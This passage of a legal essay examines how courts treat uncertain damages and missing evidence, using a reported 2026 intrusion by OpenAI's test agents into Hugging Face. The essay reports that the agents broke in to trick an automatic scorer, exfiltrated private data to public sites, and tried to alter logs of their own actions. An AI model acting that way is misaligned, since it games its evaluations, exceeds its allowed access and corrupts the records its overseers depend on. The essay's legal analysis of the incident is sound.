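Chief Justice Gageler avoided that difficulty by treating the wasted money as the damage. In his view, Cutty Sark proved a loss of A$3.7 million by showing that it had spent the money in reliance on the lease and that the breach had made the spending useless. It did not have to show that its profits were hard to prove. The council could then reduce the award by proving that the money would have been wasted anyway, because damages should not leave a claimant better off than the contract would have. He placed the legal burden of proving this on the council, although he thought the label perhaps mattered little.

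Justice Gordon regarded the spending as a way to calculate the loss. She denied that the court was relaxing the standard of proof. Cutty Sark had not proved that it would have made a profit, and the council had not proved that Cutty Sark would have made a loss, so the best evidence of the contract's value to Cutty Sark was the amount it had spent. She also objected to the plurality's sliding scale, because she did not think a trial judge should measure how much uncertainty a breach had caused and adjust the defendant's task to match. Justice Jagot agreed on this point. In her view, the presumption always has the same strength, though the evidence needed to rebut it depends on the contract, and the party in breach bears the legal burden of rebutting it.

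These differences would matter most where the claimant's prospects were very uncertain before the breach. The plurality would then make only a weak assumption, which modest evidence could displace. Under Gageler's or Jagot's approach, the defendant would still have to prove that the claimant would have lost its money.

All of them were trying to clarify *Commonwealth v Amann Aviation*, a 1991 High Court decision. The Australian government had hired Amann to patrol the northern coast by air for three years, then wrongfully ended the contract on the day the patrols began. Amann had already bought and fitted out 14 aircraft, which were worth far less on resale. The trial judge thought Amann would have made A$820,000, but halved this because the government might have found a lawful reason to end the contract. An appeals court instead awarded Amann its wasted spending, about A$5.5 million, and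 the High Court upheld this by four votes to three. The majority did not reduce the award for a 20% chance that the government would have ended the contract lawfully, partly because the government would otherwise probably have renewed it.

The judges in *Amann* wrote six separate judgments, and lawyers have argued ever since about what the case decided. Two of the majority, Chief Justice Mason and Justice Dawson, thought it fair for the government to bear the uncertainty because its own breach had caused it. They also presumed that businesses only sign contracts that will at least cover their costs. In *Cessnock* the plurality kept the fairness argument but rejected the presumption about businesses, since companies often make bad bargains. This makes the principle easier to use outside contract law, because a person can make a stranger's loss hard to prove even when there is no bargain from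 which a court could infer anything.

In a commentary named after the case, *Cessnock City Council v 123 259 932 Pty Ltd*, Mendes (2025) argues that the plurality extended *Armory* too far. The goldsmith withheld the one object that would have settled the question, whereas the council was arguably no better placed than Cutty Sark to prove what would have happened at the airport. A breach creates some guesswork in almost every contract claim, so a rule that applies whenever a breach has increased uncertainty could apply to nearly all of them. She also thinks the sliding scale is impractical and has little support in earlier cases.

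An older Australian case shows the contrast she has in mind. In *McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission* (1951), a government agency sold salvagers the wreck of an oil tanker that did not exist, and they spent about £3,000 looking for it. The agency objected that a real tanker might have been worthless. The High Court replied that the agency had to prove this, which it could not do. The breach was the whole reason nobody could value the tanker, whereas at Cessnock it only added to the uncertainty that any new business at a small airport would have faced.

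Mendes is right that *Armory* is a poor model for *Cessnock*, though she accepts that this council may have held the better evidence, since its files recorded its plans and the demand for hangars. The sliding scale also partly addresses her worry about the low threshold, because a breach that adds little uncertainty supports only a weak assumption. But the plurality did not explain how a judge should measure the uncertainty. It called the uncertainty considerable and required substantial evidence from the council, so the next defendant has little idea how much evidence to bring.

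### One loss, three awards

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can change the damages. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a young hosting company and copies its customers' files. Over the next year 400 customers leave, each of whom would have brought in another $50,000 of profit. Forty of them write that they are leaving because of the break-in, and the other 360 give no reason. The loss from the break-in is therefore between $2 million and $20 million. The company is too new to have a normal year for comparison, but a similar company that the agent did not break into loses 220 customers over the same period.

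| Approach | Departures blamed on the break-in | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Strict proof | The 40 customers who gave it as their reason | $2 million |
| Reasonable estimate | 180 (400 minus the 220 who would probably have left anyway) | $9 million |
| Top-of-range presumption | All 400, until the defendant proves otherwise | $20 million |

Under strict proof, only evidence about individual customers changes the award. The award rises to $5 million if 60 more customers testify that they left because of the break-in, and falls to $1.5 million if the defendant shows that 10 of the original 40 had already signed up with a rival.

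The estimate depends on how good the comparison is. Perhaps the other company cut its prices that year and kept customers it would normally have lost. If normal departures are better estimated at 280 than 220, the break-in accounts for only 120 and the award falls to $6 million. The company might reply that its rival had an unusually bad year, which would raise the award again.

Under the presumption, the hosting company has no reason to look for more evidence, because it is already due everything its figures allow. The defendant has to produce the evidence to reduce the award. It could present the same comparison with the other company, and if the court accepted that 220 customers would have left anyway, the award would fall from $20 million to $9 million. If it could prove only a 10% chance that each of the 360 silent customers would have left anyway, the award would fall by $1.8 million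 to $18.2 million under the arithmetic in *Cessnock*.

So the estimate and the presumption produce the same award when the defendant offers good evidence. The $11 million difference between them matters only if such evidence does not exist or the defendant fails to offer it. The claimant must still prove the upper limit of the loss. The hosting company has to show that 400 customers left and that each was worth $50,000, much as the sweep's boy needed the socket and the jewellers to prove the most his jewel could have been worth.

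The court in *Cessnock* assumed only that Cutty Sark would have recovered its costs, which was not the top of the range. With 30 years at a growing airport, the company might have made a large profit. A closer equivalent for the hosting company would be a mid-range assumption about the 360 silent customers, but the facilitation principle provides no way to choose one.

### Can the rule work between strangers?

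Most AI incidents would lead to tort claims between parties with no relevant contract. Hugging Face, for example, did not build its platform in reliance on a promise from OpenAI about how OpenAI would run its tests. But the facilitation principle is not really a contract rule. *Armory* was a tort case. The plurality in *Cessnock*, which cited the American parchment case, traced the principle to tort law before applying it to the lease. The plurality added that the principle is not limited to deliberate wrongs, so a claimant could use it against a company that had merely been careless.

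Justice Leggatt took a similar position in a 2013 English contract case, which the plurality quoted with approval. He wrote that courts may make reasonable, if anything generous, assumptions where a "breach of contract or other wrong" has created the uncertainty. Regan (2015), in *Strange but true*, noted that *Armory* had recently come up in cases about professional negligence, personal injury and phone hacking.

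The phone-hacking litigation is the closest precedent for an AI intrusion, because it also involved strangers breaking into private systems. For years, journalists at the publisher of the *Daily Mirror* listened to the voicemail of actors, sports stars and other well-known people. Nobody could establish how many messages they had heard. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Phone hacking* (2015), the journalists used pay-as-you-go phones for a couple of months at a time, then snapped the SIM cards and threw the phones into the Thames.

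The trial judge, Justice Mann, relied on *Armory* to infer how long and how often the hacking had gone on, but he limited these inferences. Invoices showed that private investigators had obtained information about the claimants, but not what it was. Mann assumed that it was serious, comparable to an itemised phone bill or a credit card bill, but not that it was as serious as medical records. He also refused to assume that every journalist had heard everything. The eight claimants received between £72,500 and £260,250 each. The English Court of Appeal quoted his reasoning at length and upheld the awards in *Representative Claimants v MGN Ltd* (2015).

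This settles, for England at least, that a court may presume facts against a wrongdoer who had no contract with the claimant. It also suggests that courts will usually stop short of assuming the worst case, even for defendants who behaved much worse than the goldsmith. If a judge took the same approach to the hosting company and assumed that two-thirds of the silent customers had left because of the break-in, the award would be $14 million. But the judge would find it hard to justify two-thirds rather than half. Mann could at least compare the missing information with the kinds of information that investigators were known to collect.

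That is the main difficulty in applying *Cessnock* to a claim between strangers. The cost of the hangar provided a figure for Cutty Sark's assumed loss, and the council had known before it signed the agreement that the building would be expensive. Hugging Face has no such figure for its lost customers, though it might for other losses. Suppose it had spent $3 million preparing a new product for July 2026 and had to abandon it because its engineers were busy rebuilding servers. A court could assume that the product would at least have earned back the $3 million unless OpenAI showed otherwise. That would follow the plurality's reasoning but extend it, since Hugging Face would not have spent the money in reliance on a promise by OpenAI. OpenAI would also object that it never had a chance to negotiate a limit on its liability, though Hugging Face had no chance to negotiate for protection either.

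Some English judges would resist going even that far. In *Porton Capital v 3M* (2011), a contract dispute that Mendes discusses, Justice Hamblen declined to apply *Armory* and warned against extending it further than necessary. The plurality in *Cessnock* said that courts have applied the principle in tort only in "particular categories of case", without listing them. None of these decisions binds a court in California, where a claim against OpenAI would probably begin.

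A careful court would probably ask which party can resolve the uncertainty. The High Court of Australia noted that its principle operates alongside an older one, from *Blatch v Archer* (1774), under which judges weigh evidence according to which side could have produced it. Hugging Face knows far more than OpenAI about why its customers leave, because it has their contracts, their complaints and its own sales figures. A judge would therefore have good reason to ask it for a proper estimate instead of presuming the maximum loss of customers. *Armory* would help Hugging Face more with questions it could answer only from OpenAI's records, such as what the agents copied and where they sent it.

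## Opaque models, missing records and withheld logs: who made the harm uncertain?

OpenAI's records can settle those questions only if the company kept them and hands them over. The wrongdoer rule covers uncertainty that the wrong created, but gaps in the evidence about an AI incident can have four causes. The developer may be unable to explain why its model acted as it did, may never have logged the model's actions, or may refuse to share the logs it has. The victim's own records may also be incomplete. A court that held the defendant responsible for all four would be blaming it for some gaps it did nothing to create.

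### What an opaque model leaves unknown

A large AI model computes its output using billions of numbers that no engineer set by hand, and nobody can read the reason for a decision from them. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that claimants are at a lasting disadvantage in proving carelessness, a defect or a causal link, both because of this opacity and because many companies may have helped build and run a system.

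Those are all questions of liability. Opacity seldom makes the amount of damage uncertain, because people can count the code repositories OpenAI's research model copied, or the customers who left afterwards, without understanding the model. Opacity also usually fails to meet the rule's condition, because the model was as opaque before the intrusion as after it, and using a technology that nobody fully understands is not in itself a legal wrong. A claimant could answer that the wrong was to let such a model run without close supervision, and that doubts about what it did resulted from that. This is a good argument, but it is about missing supervision, since better logs would remove those doubts even if the model remained opaque.

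The July agents also left more of an explanation than most software does, because they wrote out their reasoning as they worked and OpenAI kept the text. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported their conclusion that the agents could already produce an answer to any task before they attacked Hugging Face, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's technical report of the same day describes the agents as looking for the solutions. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what goes on inside a model, but here it let outsiders question OpenAI's account of the motive.

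### Records that nobody kept

Courts can apply the wrongdoer rule when logs are missing if the defendant should have kept them. The leading American example is *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1946, a few months after *Bigelow*.

Workers at a pottery plant in Michigan had to clock in, walk as far as 890 feet to their benches, put on aprons and prepare their equipment before the shift began. The company paid them from the first quarter-hour after they clocked in until the last quarter-hour before they clocked out. A worker whose clock card showed 8 hours and 56 minutes could therefore receive eight hours' pay. The clocks recorded when workers arrived, but not when they started working, so nobody could say how much of the 56 minutes was work. An appeals court ruled against the workers because they could not prove their exact hours.

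The Supreme Court thought this would reward employers for ignoring a federal statute requiring them to keep proper records. It held that workers must first prove they did some work without proper pay. They can then show how much by "just and reasonable inference". The employer may answer with precise records or with evidence that the inference is unreasonable. If it has neither, a court may award an approximate sum. The distinction between fact and amount comes from the parchment case, which the Supreme Court cited. The employer's duty to keep records gave the Court an additional reason to make the employer bear the uncertainty.

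The pottery workers gained little, because the trial judge later found the disputed minutes too trivial to pay for and Congress abolished most claims for walking time in 1947. But courts kept using the method for dealing with missing records. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), Tyson had not recorded how long workers at an Iowa pork plant took to put on and remove protective gear. The workers' expert analysed 744 video recordings and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in one department and 21.25 in another. The jury awarded about $2.9 million, less than half of what those averages implied, and the Supreme Court upheld the use of his study.

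A claimant using this approach against an AI company would need to show that the company had a duty to keep logs. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, but it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI's test was research. In an American negligence claim, Hugging Face could argue that any reasonable laboratory would log what its agents do while they practise breaking into computers.

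California has a precedent for this type of argument. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool with no witnesses. The law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or post a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have seen what happened. A court might apply the same reasoning to an AI company that skipped monitoring, since a monitor can both stop an agent and record what it did.

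The comparison works less well for the July intrusion. OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring that might have led to a warning for Hugging Face, but much of the record survived because OpenAI still had the agents' transcripts and could study them later. Its technical report describes some of the losses in detail. One agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive of test material, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

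### Records that somebody destroyed

If a party destroys evidence, which lawyers call spoliation, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party, because people do not usually destroy documents that help them. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has limited this "adverse inference" for electronic records in American federal courts.

The rule applies only if a party should have preserved the information because it expected a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing files. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information before presuming that the files were unfavourable, telling the jury that it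 may presume so, or deciding the whole case against the party. Some federal courts had allowed this presumption when a party was merely careless. The committee that drafted the rule rejected that approach because a careless company is about as likely to lose helpful files as harmful ones.

That makes the rule much narrower than *Mt. Clemens*, which did not require the workers to prove intent. The difference is reasonable, because *Mt. Clemens* only let workers offer an estimate, while an adverse inference may decide a disputed fact without one. But a company that deletes its logs every week, before anyone expects a lawsuit, does not breach Rule 37(e), so a claimant would have to find a separate duty to keep the logs.

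OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence had probably begun by 20 July, when it found signs that its agents were behind the intrusion. On 5 July, after agents had taken over the software service they were using as a message board, the company had taken the service offline and preserved its storage. On 20 July it began preserving material that the agents had left in a public account elsewhere. In the same response, it wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and started rebuilding the affected cluster. If it didn't copy those machines first, it may have lost some evidence, but it had an obvious security reason to act quickly. Its conduct doesn't look suspicious, and Hugging Face would find it very hard to prove that OpenAI intended to deprive it of evidence.

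AI agents can also tamper with records. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the July agents had undertaken a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors see, but another developer's agents may succeed. Rule 37(e) would be a poor fit if an agent did erase its logs, because the rule depends on the party's intent, and these agents were trying to fool a scoring program. Even if a court treated an agent's aims as the company's own, much as Lior's comparison with employees suggests, cheating on a test differs from hiding evidence from an opponent. *Mt. Clemens* would be more useful to the claimant, because a company that lets its agents edit their own logs has arguably failed to keep adequate records, whatever the agents were trying to do.

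These limits apply in federal court. In California's state courts, a jury may consider whether a party wilfully suppressed evidence.

### Lost evidence as a harm in itself

The law professors Ariel Porat and Alex Stein propose a broader solution, most fully in their book *Tort Liability under Uncertainty* (2001). They argue that someone who wrongfully weakens another person's ability to prove a claim causes a distinct harm, which they call evidential damage. If the defendant accused of the underlying wrong also caused the evidential damage, the court could require that defendant to disprove the claim. If someone else caused it, the claimant could sue that person for the value of what the claimant could no longer prove.

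Suppose a company would have a 60% chance of winning $10 million with a developer's logs, but a 20% chance without them. Losing the logs reduces the expected value of its claim from $6 million to $2 million, so the evidential damage is $4 million.

The main objection is that nobody can know the 60% figure without seeing the logs. The logs might have shown that the agent never touched the company's files, in which case their loss did the company no harm and the $4 million is a windfall. Porat and Stein reply that the company has lost something in either case, because it can no longer establish what happened. A court that must decide without the evidence may err, and it is fairer to place that risk on the party whose fault created it.

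The reply supports shifting the burden of proof better than it supports awarding a separate sum. A separate award depends on two invented probabilities, whereas shifting the burden doesn't require guessing what the logs contained and still lets a defendant with other evidence defend itself.

California's highest court rejected a separate claim for similar reasons in *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998). A child injured at birth accused a hospital of deliberately destroying records of his heartbeat during labour. The court refused to let him sue for the destruction itself. It thought that courts could usually not tell what the missing evidence would have shown, and that adverse inferences and penalties within the original lawsuit were a better remedy. But California courts have occasionally shifted the burden of proof. In *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), a lawyer failed to preserve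 the car that his client needed as evidence against its manufacturer. When she sued the lawyer, an appeals court made him prove that she would have lost anyway.

### The demand for the agent traces

A court can still order a party to produce logs that it has withheld rather than destroyed. The intrusion did not prevent anyone from reading OpenAI's logs, so if they contain an answer that Hugging Face lacks, the uncertainty comes from OpenAI's later decision to withhold them. The goldsmith in *Armory* was in much the same position, since he could have settled the argument by producing the stones.

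Four days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, Delangue called for "radical transparency". TechSpot reported that he wanted the complete agent traces so that researchers could study the behaviour directly instead of relying on a company's summary. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more detail, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who wanted a transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, published a list of 13 points to investigate.

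Greenblatt soon had a chance to pursue some of them. He and two METR researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR and Redwood Research, which took no payment from the company. Their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems or how OpenAI had conducted its investigation.

Forlini noted that OpenAI's 37-page report contained no computer code and left out both the instructions that the company's researchers had given the agents and the more alarming messages between agents that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month. The report quoted a short note in which an agent asked others to upload a missing file, and included another message that was invented as an illustration. Hugging Face's shorter report included lines of code and evidence from its own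 systems.

These omissions would matter at different stages of a lawsuit. The missing instructions bear on liability, because they could show whether OpenAI had told its agents to stay inside the test, but they don't bear on the size of any loss. The complete traces could help establish the loss, since they should show which files left Hugging Face and where each copy went. They would not show who else obtained the data. The agents placed some private data in public datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, so Hugging Face would probably hold any record of who downloaded it. The agents also sent results through public text-sharing sites, and only the operators of those sites could know who else viewed the results.

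OpenAI was free to refuse Delangue's request, because it had no general duty to give its logs to a company that had not sued it. In a lawsuit, Hugging Face could demand them through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. OpenAI might object that part of the material is confidential, because its outside lawyers had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist them. That objection could protect some analysis written for the lawyers, but not the underlying logs. OpenAI might have to hand over the analysis too. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its data breach despite a similar objection.

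Under Rule 37(b), a federal judge could treat the disputed facts as proved if OpenAI disobeyed a discovery order. The judge would not need to find the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for an adverse inference. This sanction is close to the presumption in *Armory*, and it gives a defendant a strong reason to produce logs that show a limited loss. For example, if OpenAI defied an order to disclose what its agents had taken from a server, the judge could assume they had taken everything on it. Hugging Face would still have to show what those files were worth.

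State governments can obtain documents before they sue. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking the company to preserve 11 classes of material, including everything about the intrusion, any earlier break-ins by its agents, the notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves, and staff warnings about safeguards. They warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to penalties for spoliation. After receiving the letter, OpenAI would struggle to claim that a lawsuit was unexpected.

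Several states then issued subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. Alabama issued one in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*) and Delaware (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026) also issued them. The evidence goes to the states' lawyers, so Hugging Face benefits only if the material later becomes public or a court gives the company access.

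California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort, including detailed technical and independent reports.

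Bonta's complaint resembles the reasoning behind the wrongdoer rule, but he is not using it to estimate a loss. According to the same article, he wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up the profits from practices he considers dangerous. Both sides have a point. OpenAI disclosed much more than companies usually do after a security failure, including evidence against itself, but it also chose what to leave out and set the period that outside reviewers examined. A court should therefore hesitate to presume that OpenAI is hiding a larger loss, but it should still order OpenAI to produce the traces.

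### Gaps in the victim's own records

Some of the missing evidence would have come from Hugging Face. Its timeline, as quoted by Schneier, covers the roughly 17,600 actions that its investigators "were able to recover", so there may have been more. Hugging Face said that the agents had worked from many short-lived computing environments, and that investigators had to separate real damage from decoy activity. The investigators first tried to analyze the evidence with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. They then used an openly available model on the company's own machines.

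The wrongdoer rule should cover gaps in the evidence that the decoys or short-lived environments caused, because they were part of the intrusion, but not gaps that would have existed anyway. Suppose Hugging Face keeps a server's access records for only seven days, and an investigator arrives on the eighth. The company cannot blame OpenAI for the missing records, though it could if an agent had deleted them on the second day. A court would also not blame OpenAI for a lack of evidence about why customers left if Hugging Face had never asked them.

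Hugging Face's repairs are harder to judge. Like OpenAI, it rebuilt its compromised machines, which may have erased evidence. It would be unfair to hold this against a victim that was trying to stop an attack, and the intrusion made the rebuilding necessary. But a claimant that expects to sue has the same duty to preserve evidence as a defendant. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police by 16 July, so OpenAI could fairly ask whether Hugging Face copied the machines before rebuilding them.

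One side's records can often fill gaps in the other's. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that the address of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its own investigation. Neither company could have been as sure from its own records alone. A court should therefore require both sides to exchange logs before it presumes anything against either.

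### What Europe's new rules presume

European lawmakers have addressed missing evidence in the revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) explains that the directive now counts software and AI systems as products and does not require an injured person to prove that the producer was careless. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

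The directive makes two of these easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

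Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. For very complex products, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it after disclosure. This provision for complex products deals with the model's opacity, which the wrongdoer rule mostly cannot do, and it applies without proof that the defendant's wrong made the model opaque. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

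None of these presumptions covers the amount of damage. Suppose a family buys an AI assistant in 2027 and it erases 20 years of their photographs. The maker refuses to disclose its logs, so the court presumes a defect. Erased files are a typical result of that kind of defect, so the court also presumes causation. The family must still prove that the photographs existed and what it would cost to recover them. National law decides whether they can also claim for distress.

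The directive also allows only individuals to seek compensation, and only for losses from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for such purposes. A purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself, so a user whose access token leaked without further consequences would get nothing under the directive.

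The European Commission had proposed a second, broader law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, for any type of loss that national law already compensates. *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (Noto La Diega and Bezerra, 2024) describes the directive's two main tools as better access to evidence and a presumed causal link between the defendant's fault and the damage done by the AI. Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence about high-risk systems. If a company ignored a disclosure or preservation order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

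Under the withdrawn draft law, claimants would in most cases still have had to prove fault before the court presumed causation. This was more cautious than the presumption of fault for those who operate AI that De Chiara and colleagues describe. Noto La Diega and Bezerra considered the draft's approach insufficient for models that behave unpredictably, and favoured a move towards strict liability.

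The proposal would probably have done little for Hugging Face even if its claim had fallen under European law. A research model under test is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, and OpenAI already accepts that its agents carried out the intrusion. The proposal also left the calculation of damages to national law, which is generous to claimants in some countries. Section 287 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, for example, lets a judge estimate a loss after weighing all the circumstances, regardless of whose fault the uncertainty was.

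## Misuse that cannot be verified: uncertainty about whether any harm occurred

Even complete logs from both companies would leave some harm in doubt. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the owner cannot tell from it whether anyone is using the copy. A rival could learn from private code and improve its own product without any outward sign. Someone who copied an AI model could run it on private servers, where its developer would never see it.

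If nobody can find out whether the misuse took place, the fact of damage is uncertain. The wrongdoer rule usually helps claimants only when the amount of damage is uncertain, so it does not help this claimant.

A claimant is better off if the suspected misuser is the defendant. OpenAI's records should show whether it used Hugging Face's code, so a court could draw an adverse inference if the company refused to produce them. But OpenAI has no records of what a stranger did with data that its agents left in public. The intrusion still created the doubt about whether anyone misused that data, so it is fair to ask why the rule should not cover this case too.

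### Is zero just another amount?

Zero is one possible amount of loss, so if a court may choose a figure between $2 million and $20 million on rough evidence, it is not obvious why it may not choose one between zero and $50 million.

One answer is that the two estimates differ in quality. The methods in *Bigelow* gave about $116,000 and $126,000, so any award near those figures was probably close to the actual loss. If there is a 10% chance that misuse cost a company $50 million and a 90% chance that it cost nothing, the expected loss is $5 million, but the actual loss is either nothing or $50 million. The requirement to prove some harm also limits who can sue. If courts treated zero as just another possible amount of damages, everyone whose data a careless company had exposed could ask a court to value their loss without showing that they had suffered one.

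The objection is right that the line can move, because it depends on which harms the law recognises. Li's *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* separates harm, a disadvantage someone has already experienced, from damage, which is harm the law recognises. If the law treats secrecy as valuable in itself, the owner of private code suffers damage on the day an agent copies it, and later misuse affects only the amount. But if the law recognises only lost money, the owner has not yet proved any damage.

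OpenAI's agents, for example, copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Developers use such data to test AI models, and the results are unreliable if a model may have been trained on the answers. Once the data had been public, its owner had a reason to replace it even if nobody had downloaded it. The owner could therefore claim the cost of replacement without proving any misuse.

Some legal systems already draw the line between the fact of a loss and its amount in a different place, as the High Court of Australia did in *Cessnock*. Germany's section 287 lets a judge decide both whether a loss followed and how large it was, once the claimant has proved that the defendant infringed a protected right. The distinction is therefore a practical one. Courts dealing with exposed data have mostly argued about which harms to recognise.

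### Exposed data in American courts

A claimant in a United States federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The court uses standing to decide whether it may hear the claim and the fact of damage to decide whether the claimant is entitled to compensation, but in data cases both usually depend on the same evidence.

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, checked consumers' names against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people as potential matches. A car dealer saw one of these alerts and refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive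 damages.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 members of the group had standing to claim damages. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about them to other businesses, an injury the majority considered similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but the parties had agreed that TransUnion sent none of their reports to potential creditors during a seven-month period. The majority compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a drawer.

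Like the parchment case, the decision separates harm that is difficult to measure from harm that may not exist. The majority accepted that courts can compensate an actual injury that is "not readily quantifiable", but held that a mere risk of future harm is not enough for damages. It gave the example of a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and has no reason to sue if she arrives safely.

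The example works because the woman knows she got home. TransUnion had argued that time eventually reveals whether a risk has turned into harm. That is often true of bank account fraud but much less true of copied code, whose owner may never learn whether a rival used it. The majority's reasoning is therefore weakest for misuse that leaves no trace, although its rule still places the burden on the claimant.

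The 6,332 also had some indirect evidence. Their claim covered 46 months, and they had all asked for copies of their credit reports. People usually do this when they are about to apply for credit, so TransUnion had probably sent out many of their reports in the other 39 months. The majority called this a serious argument but found it too weak, partly because the claimants' lawyers could have contacted the people concerned. It cited an old maxim that a party who offers weak evidence when strong evidence is available probably has something to hide. A court following *Armory* might have applied the same maxim to TransUnion, which presumably had records of its own sales.

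Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that courts had traditionally heard claims for the violation of a private right, such as trespass, without proof of actual damage. His view could still matter in state courts, which the Supreme Court's standing rule does not bind, although negligence claims require actual harm there too.

Federal judges have since had to decide how much evidence of misuse is enough. In the Fourth Circuit's *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), hackers took nearly three million driver's licence numbers from an insurer. Two of the four named claimants had found their numbers on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. The appeals court let those two seek damages without evidence that anyone had used the numbers, because their injury resembled the public disclosure of private information. The other two knew only that the hackers had their numbers, and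 the court upheld the dismissal of their claims.

Meal, in *Time for SCOTUS to Step In*, objects that a sale on the dark web is a private deal between criminals. The court itself accepted that possibly nobody would see or buy a particular listing. The objection is fair if disclosure means that people actually read the information, but the court's test was whether many people could read it, much as a small newspaper publishes a secret even if few readers reach the page. The insurer asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the parties settled, and Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reported that the ruling remains in place.

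If this test were applied loosely to the July intrusion, the owner of the evaluation data would have a stronger claim than the owner of the code, because the agents put the data in a public dataset but only downloaded the code. The claim over the encrypted archive would fall in between, because anyone could have copied the archive but only someone with the key could read it. The comparison is imperfect because the Fourth Circuit's reasoning rests on people's privacy claims, and a company would more naturally rely on trade-secret law.

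Other courts still ask for evidence of misuse. In April 2026, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim by a customer of Bitcoin Depot, which runs cryptocurrency cash machines, because the customer had not identified any specific misuse of his data (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026, *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue*). According to Orrick (2026), the judge was looking for something like a dark-web listing or an actual identity theft. Victims may therefore have a weaker claim if the thief uses their data discreetly than if the thief advertises it.

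### Fear and loss of control in Europe

European courts have gone further by recognising harms that a claimant can prove without knowing what the thief did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for non-material damage, such as distress. Nešpor (2025) notes that the GDPR's examples of damage include loss of control over personal data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted this right in May 2023 (Kohajda and Otta, 2025, *The Court of Justice and Compensation for Non-Material Damage*). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and one man took offence at the party it assigned to him. The court held that a claimant must prove a breach of the GDPR, actual damage and a causal link between them (CEE Legal Matters, *EU*). It did not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

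A second case that year concerned Bulgaria's tax authority. Hackers broke into its systems in 2019, and personal data about millions of people appeared on the internet. According to the CJEU's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), the court ruled that fear of possible misuse can in itself be non-material damage, but national courts must still check that the fear is well founded.

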